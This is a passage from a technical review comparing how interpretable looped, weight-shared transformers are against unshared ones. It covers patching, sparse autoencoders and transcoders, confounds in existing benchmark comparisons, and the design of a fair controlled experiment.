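A computation can still be concentrated in a small part of the model. In one graph-walk model, Wu and colleagues copied one head's attention pattern from a steered run into an unsteered one. Next-node accuracy rose from 68.3% to 89.4%, compared with 93.8% when they copied all four heads in that layer.

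Wang and Reid warn that in a looped model, an ordinary activation recorder overwrites a layer's saved state each time the layer runs, so it keeps only the last loop without reporting an error.

*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) estimates how much training examples influence a prediction through each loop. In a model that looped a single layer, this influence faded more slowly across loops on hard puzzles than on easy ones. Later loops therefore matter more for hard puzzles, but the method does not show what those loops compute.

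Sesodia and colleagues' link-following comparison, which matched executed depth, comes closest to a fair test of whether weight sharing makes intermediate steps readable. The intermediate nodes became readable one after another in the looped models, but only near the end of the unshared model. However, a readable node did not capture everything the next loop used.

### Features and circuits

Much interpretability research on standard transformers uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For a state h, an autoencoder computes

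z = max(0, E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

where z lists how active each feature is and ĥ is the reconstructed state. Researchers train E, D, b and c to make ĥ close to h while keeping most of z at zero. A transcoder has the same form but takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, so it describes what the MLP does. An attribution graph then shows which features caused which others on a particular prompt.

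In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues compared features in adjacent layers of standard models. Many features carried over from the previous layer, some were approximate logical combinations of earlier features, and some became more specialised in later layers.

A short literature search found no equivalent for looped language models, and no study that trains sparse autoencoders or transcoders on such a model or traces an attribution graph through its loops. The field is growing quickly, so the search may have missed such work. *WriteSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to recurrent states, but the recurrence appears to run from token to token, not over depth.

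Wang and Reid's count of concepts across loops is the nearest substitute for feature tracking. It showed "Italy" growing in Ouro while "euro" faded. They rebuilt each state from a dictionary of Jacobian lens directions and counted a token if its direction was among the first 25 selected and had a coefficient above 5% of the state's length. The dictionary contains only single tokens, so it can't find a feature that doesn't correspond to one. It also accounted for just 4.3% of the variance of Qwen's states.

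Counts like these depend on the method. When the researchers asked the models to keep a list of words in mind, they found 2.4 words in Ouro and 0.7 in Qwen with a measure based on token ranks, but 4.9 and 2.0 with the dictionary method. Comparing how many concepts two models contain therefore requires using the same method for both, and even then a higher count may only mean that one model's states are easier to decode.

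The closest work to a circuit analysis is Wu and colleagues' patching of attention heads. It identifies heads that route information on particular tasks, but does not trace a complete path from the input through each loop's features to the answer.

Transcoders would be a good test of whether weight sharing reduces the work of interpreting a model. An unshared model needs a separate transcoder for every layer, and researchers then have to match features between layers. Each MLP in a looped model computes the same function in every loop, so one transcoder per MLP could work for every loop, and a feature would keep the same index throughout. Researchers could train a transcoder on one loop, test it on the others, and compare it with one trained on all loops together. If the single-loop transcoder failed on the other loops, the MLP would be receiving different kinds of input in different loops.

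Small errors could also build up, because the same imperfect transcoder would replace the MLP in every loop. Suppose it adds an error of size ε each time, always in the same direction, and each error then shrinks by a factor of 0.892 per loop, as random noise did in Huginn. The total approaches

ε / (1 − 0.892) ≈ 9.3ε

so a transcoder that fits one loop well could still give a poor account of the whole computation.

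### What existing comparisons confound

Qwen3.6-27B has about ten times as many parameters as Ouro-2.6B and eight times as many as Huginn. The three models also differ in training data, supervision and input injection, so the table above can't isolate the effect of weight sharing. *Closing the Loop* (2026) makes a similar point about performance. The main results reported for Ouro and Huginn compare them with unshared models trained on other data, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from looping.

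Several groups have trained better controls, though mainly to compare performance:

- *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) compares eight layers looped twice with 16 unshared layers, both with and without experts.
- *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) compares looped models with an unlooped control trained on the same 50 billion tokens. All the looped models finished ahead on two sets of grade-school mathematics problems.
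- *Closing the Loop* uses one unshared control with as many parameters as the looped model and another that uses as much computation.
- Blayney and colleagues' unlooped version of Parcae matches the looped one in stored size but not in executed depth.

Huang and colleagues converted Ouro's design into Huginn's one choice at a time. Every looped version had the same width, stored 730 million parameters, executed 112 layers and was trained on 336 billion tokens from the same dataset. The last two rows show the controls, which don't share weights.

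| Version | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro's design: 28 layers, four loops | 46.3% | 55.0% | 20.8% |
| with prelude and coda: 12 shared layers, eight loops | 47.3% | 62.0% | 32.8% |
| with input injection as well | 49.8% | 59.5% | 29.2% |
| with a random starting state as well | 48.5% | 60.7% | 27.4% |
| Unshared, 28 layers | 39.9% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| Unshared, 112 layers | 54.9% | 64.2% | 47.6% |

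This series isolates input injection and the random starting state, but it isolates the prelude and coda less cleanly. When the researchers added them, they also had to shrink the shared block from 28 layers to 12 and double the number of loops to keep the stored and executed depths constant. Any of these changes could explain a difference in how readable the states are.

Deep supervision is probably the main reason Ouro's states are readable, but the series does not vary it. Every version normalises only the inputs to attention and MLP layers, so the series can't show whether stream normalisation causes Huginn's unusual stages, as Blayney and colleagues argue. Huang and colleagues have not yet repeated the runs with other random seeds. On MATH500, the version with a random starting state answered nine fewer of the 500 questions correctly, a difference that could easily be chance.

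### A fair comparison

A fair test would start with two models of the same width and executed depth, trained on the same data in the same order, one with shared weights and one without. Huang and colleagues' looped models and their 112-layer control nearly meet these conditions.

The unshared model in such a pair has more parameters, so the test also needs controls for size. The 28-layer model matches the stored parameters but executes fewer layers. Matching both the parameters and the executed layers would require an unshared 112-layer model of about half the width, since the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width. But a narrower state has fewer dimensions in which to keep features separate, which could affect interpretability. Neither control is sufficient alone, so a result would be more convincing if it held against both.

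Deep supervision needs its own control. Researchers could train the shared and unshared models both with and without it, applying the extra losses to the unshared model after layers 28, 56 and 84, where the shared model's loops end. If both supervised models became readable at those points, the cause would be the supervision, not the shared weights. Researchers could vary input injection in the same way, because an unshared stack can also receive the encoded input again at fixed depths. Testing every combination of weight sharing, deep supervision and input injection takes eight models, or 24 with three random seeds each.

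The five criteria would then become measurements:

- Number of mechanisms: how many transcoder features does it take to reproduce each model's behaviour to a given accuracy, and how much do separate transcoders for each loop improve the fit?
- Readout: how well does a lens or probe trained at one depth work at the others?
- Location: how few heads, positions and virtual layers have to be patched to transfer an answer?
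- Editing: how often does a swapped concept change the answer as intended, and does the edit survive to the last layer?
- Steps: on problems with known intermediate results, can researchers decode each result, and does replacing it change the answer accordingly?

The models also have to be able to do the tasks, which was a problem for Huginn in the concept-swapping test. Restricting the test to questions that both models answer correctly would help.

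People disagree about how to account for differences in capability when comparing how interpretable models are. Commenting on *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (Arike, 2025), nostalgebraist asked for comparisons with standard transformers that use the same amount of computation. He also argued that comparing equally capable models misses what matters, which is how readable the best available model is, because a new architecture may be more capable. Arike replied that comparisons at similar capability are still useful for choosing the architecture that does the least hidden reasoning. They were discussing written reasoning, but the same choice arises when interpreting internal states. Reporting accuracy next to each interpretability score would support both kinds of comparison. Gao and colleagues do this for sparse models. They found that greater sparsity made circuits easier to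 understand but lowered capability, and that larger models improved the trade-off.

Two of Huang and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models are a promising pair for comparing interpretability. The looped model stores 8 billion parameters and its unshared counterpart stores 32 billion, but both execute 112 layers and apply about 3.2 billion parameters to each token. The looped model scored 66.8% on MMLU and the unshared model 67.1%. Both scored 53.4% on MATH500, although the unshared model was eight points ahead on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Because the models perform nearly equally on many tasks, differences in readouts or edits would be easier to attribute to the architecture. The study compares their benchmark scores and how evenly they use their experts, but doesn't include those interpretability tests.
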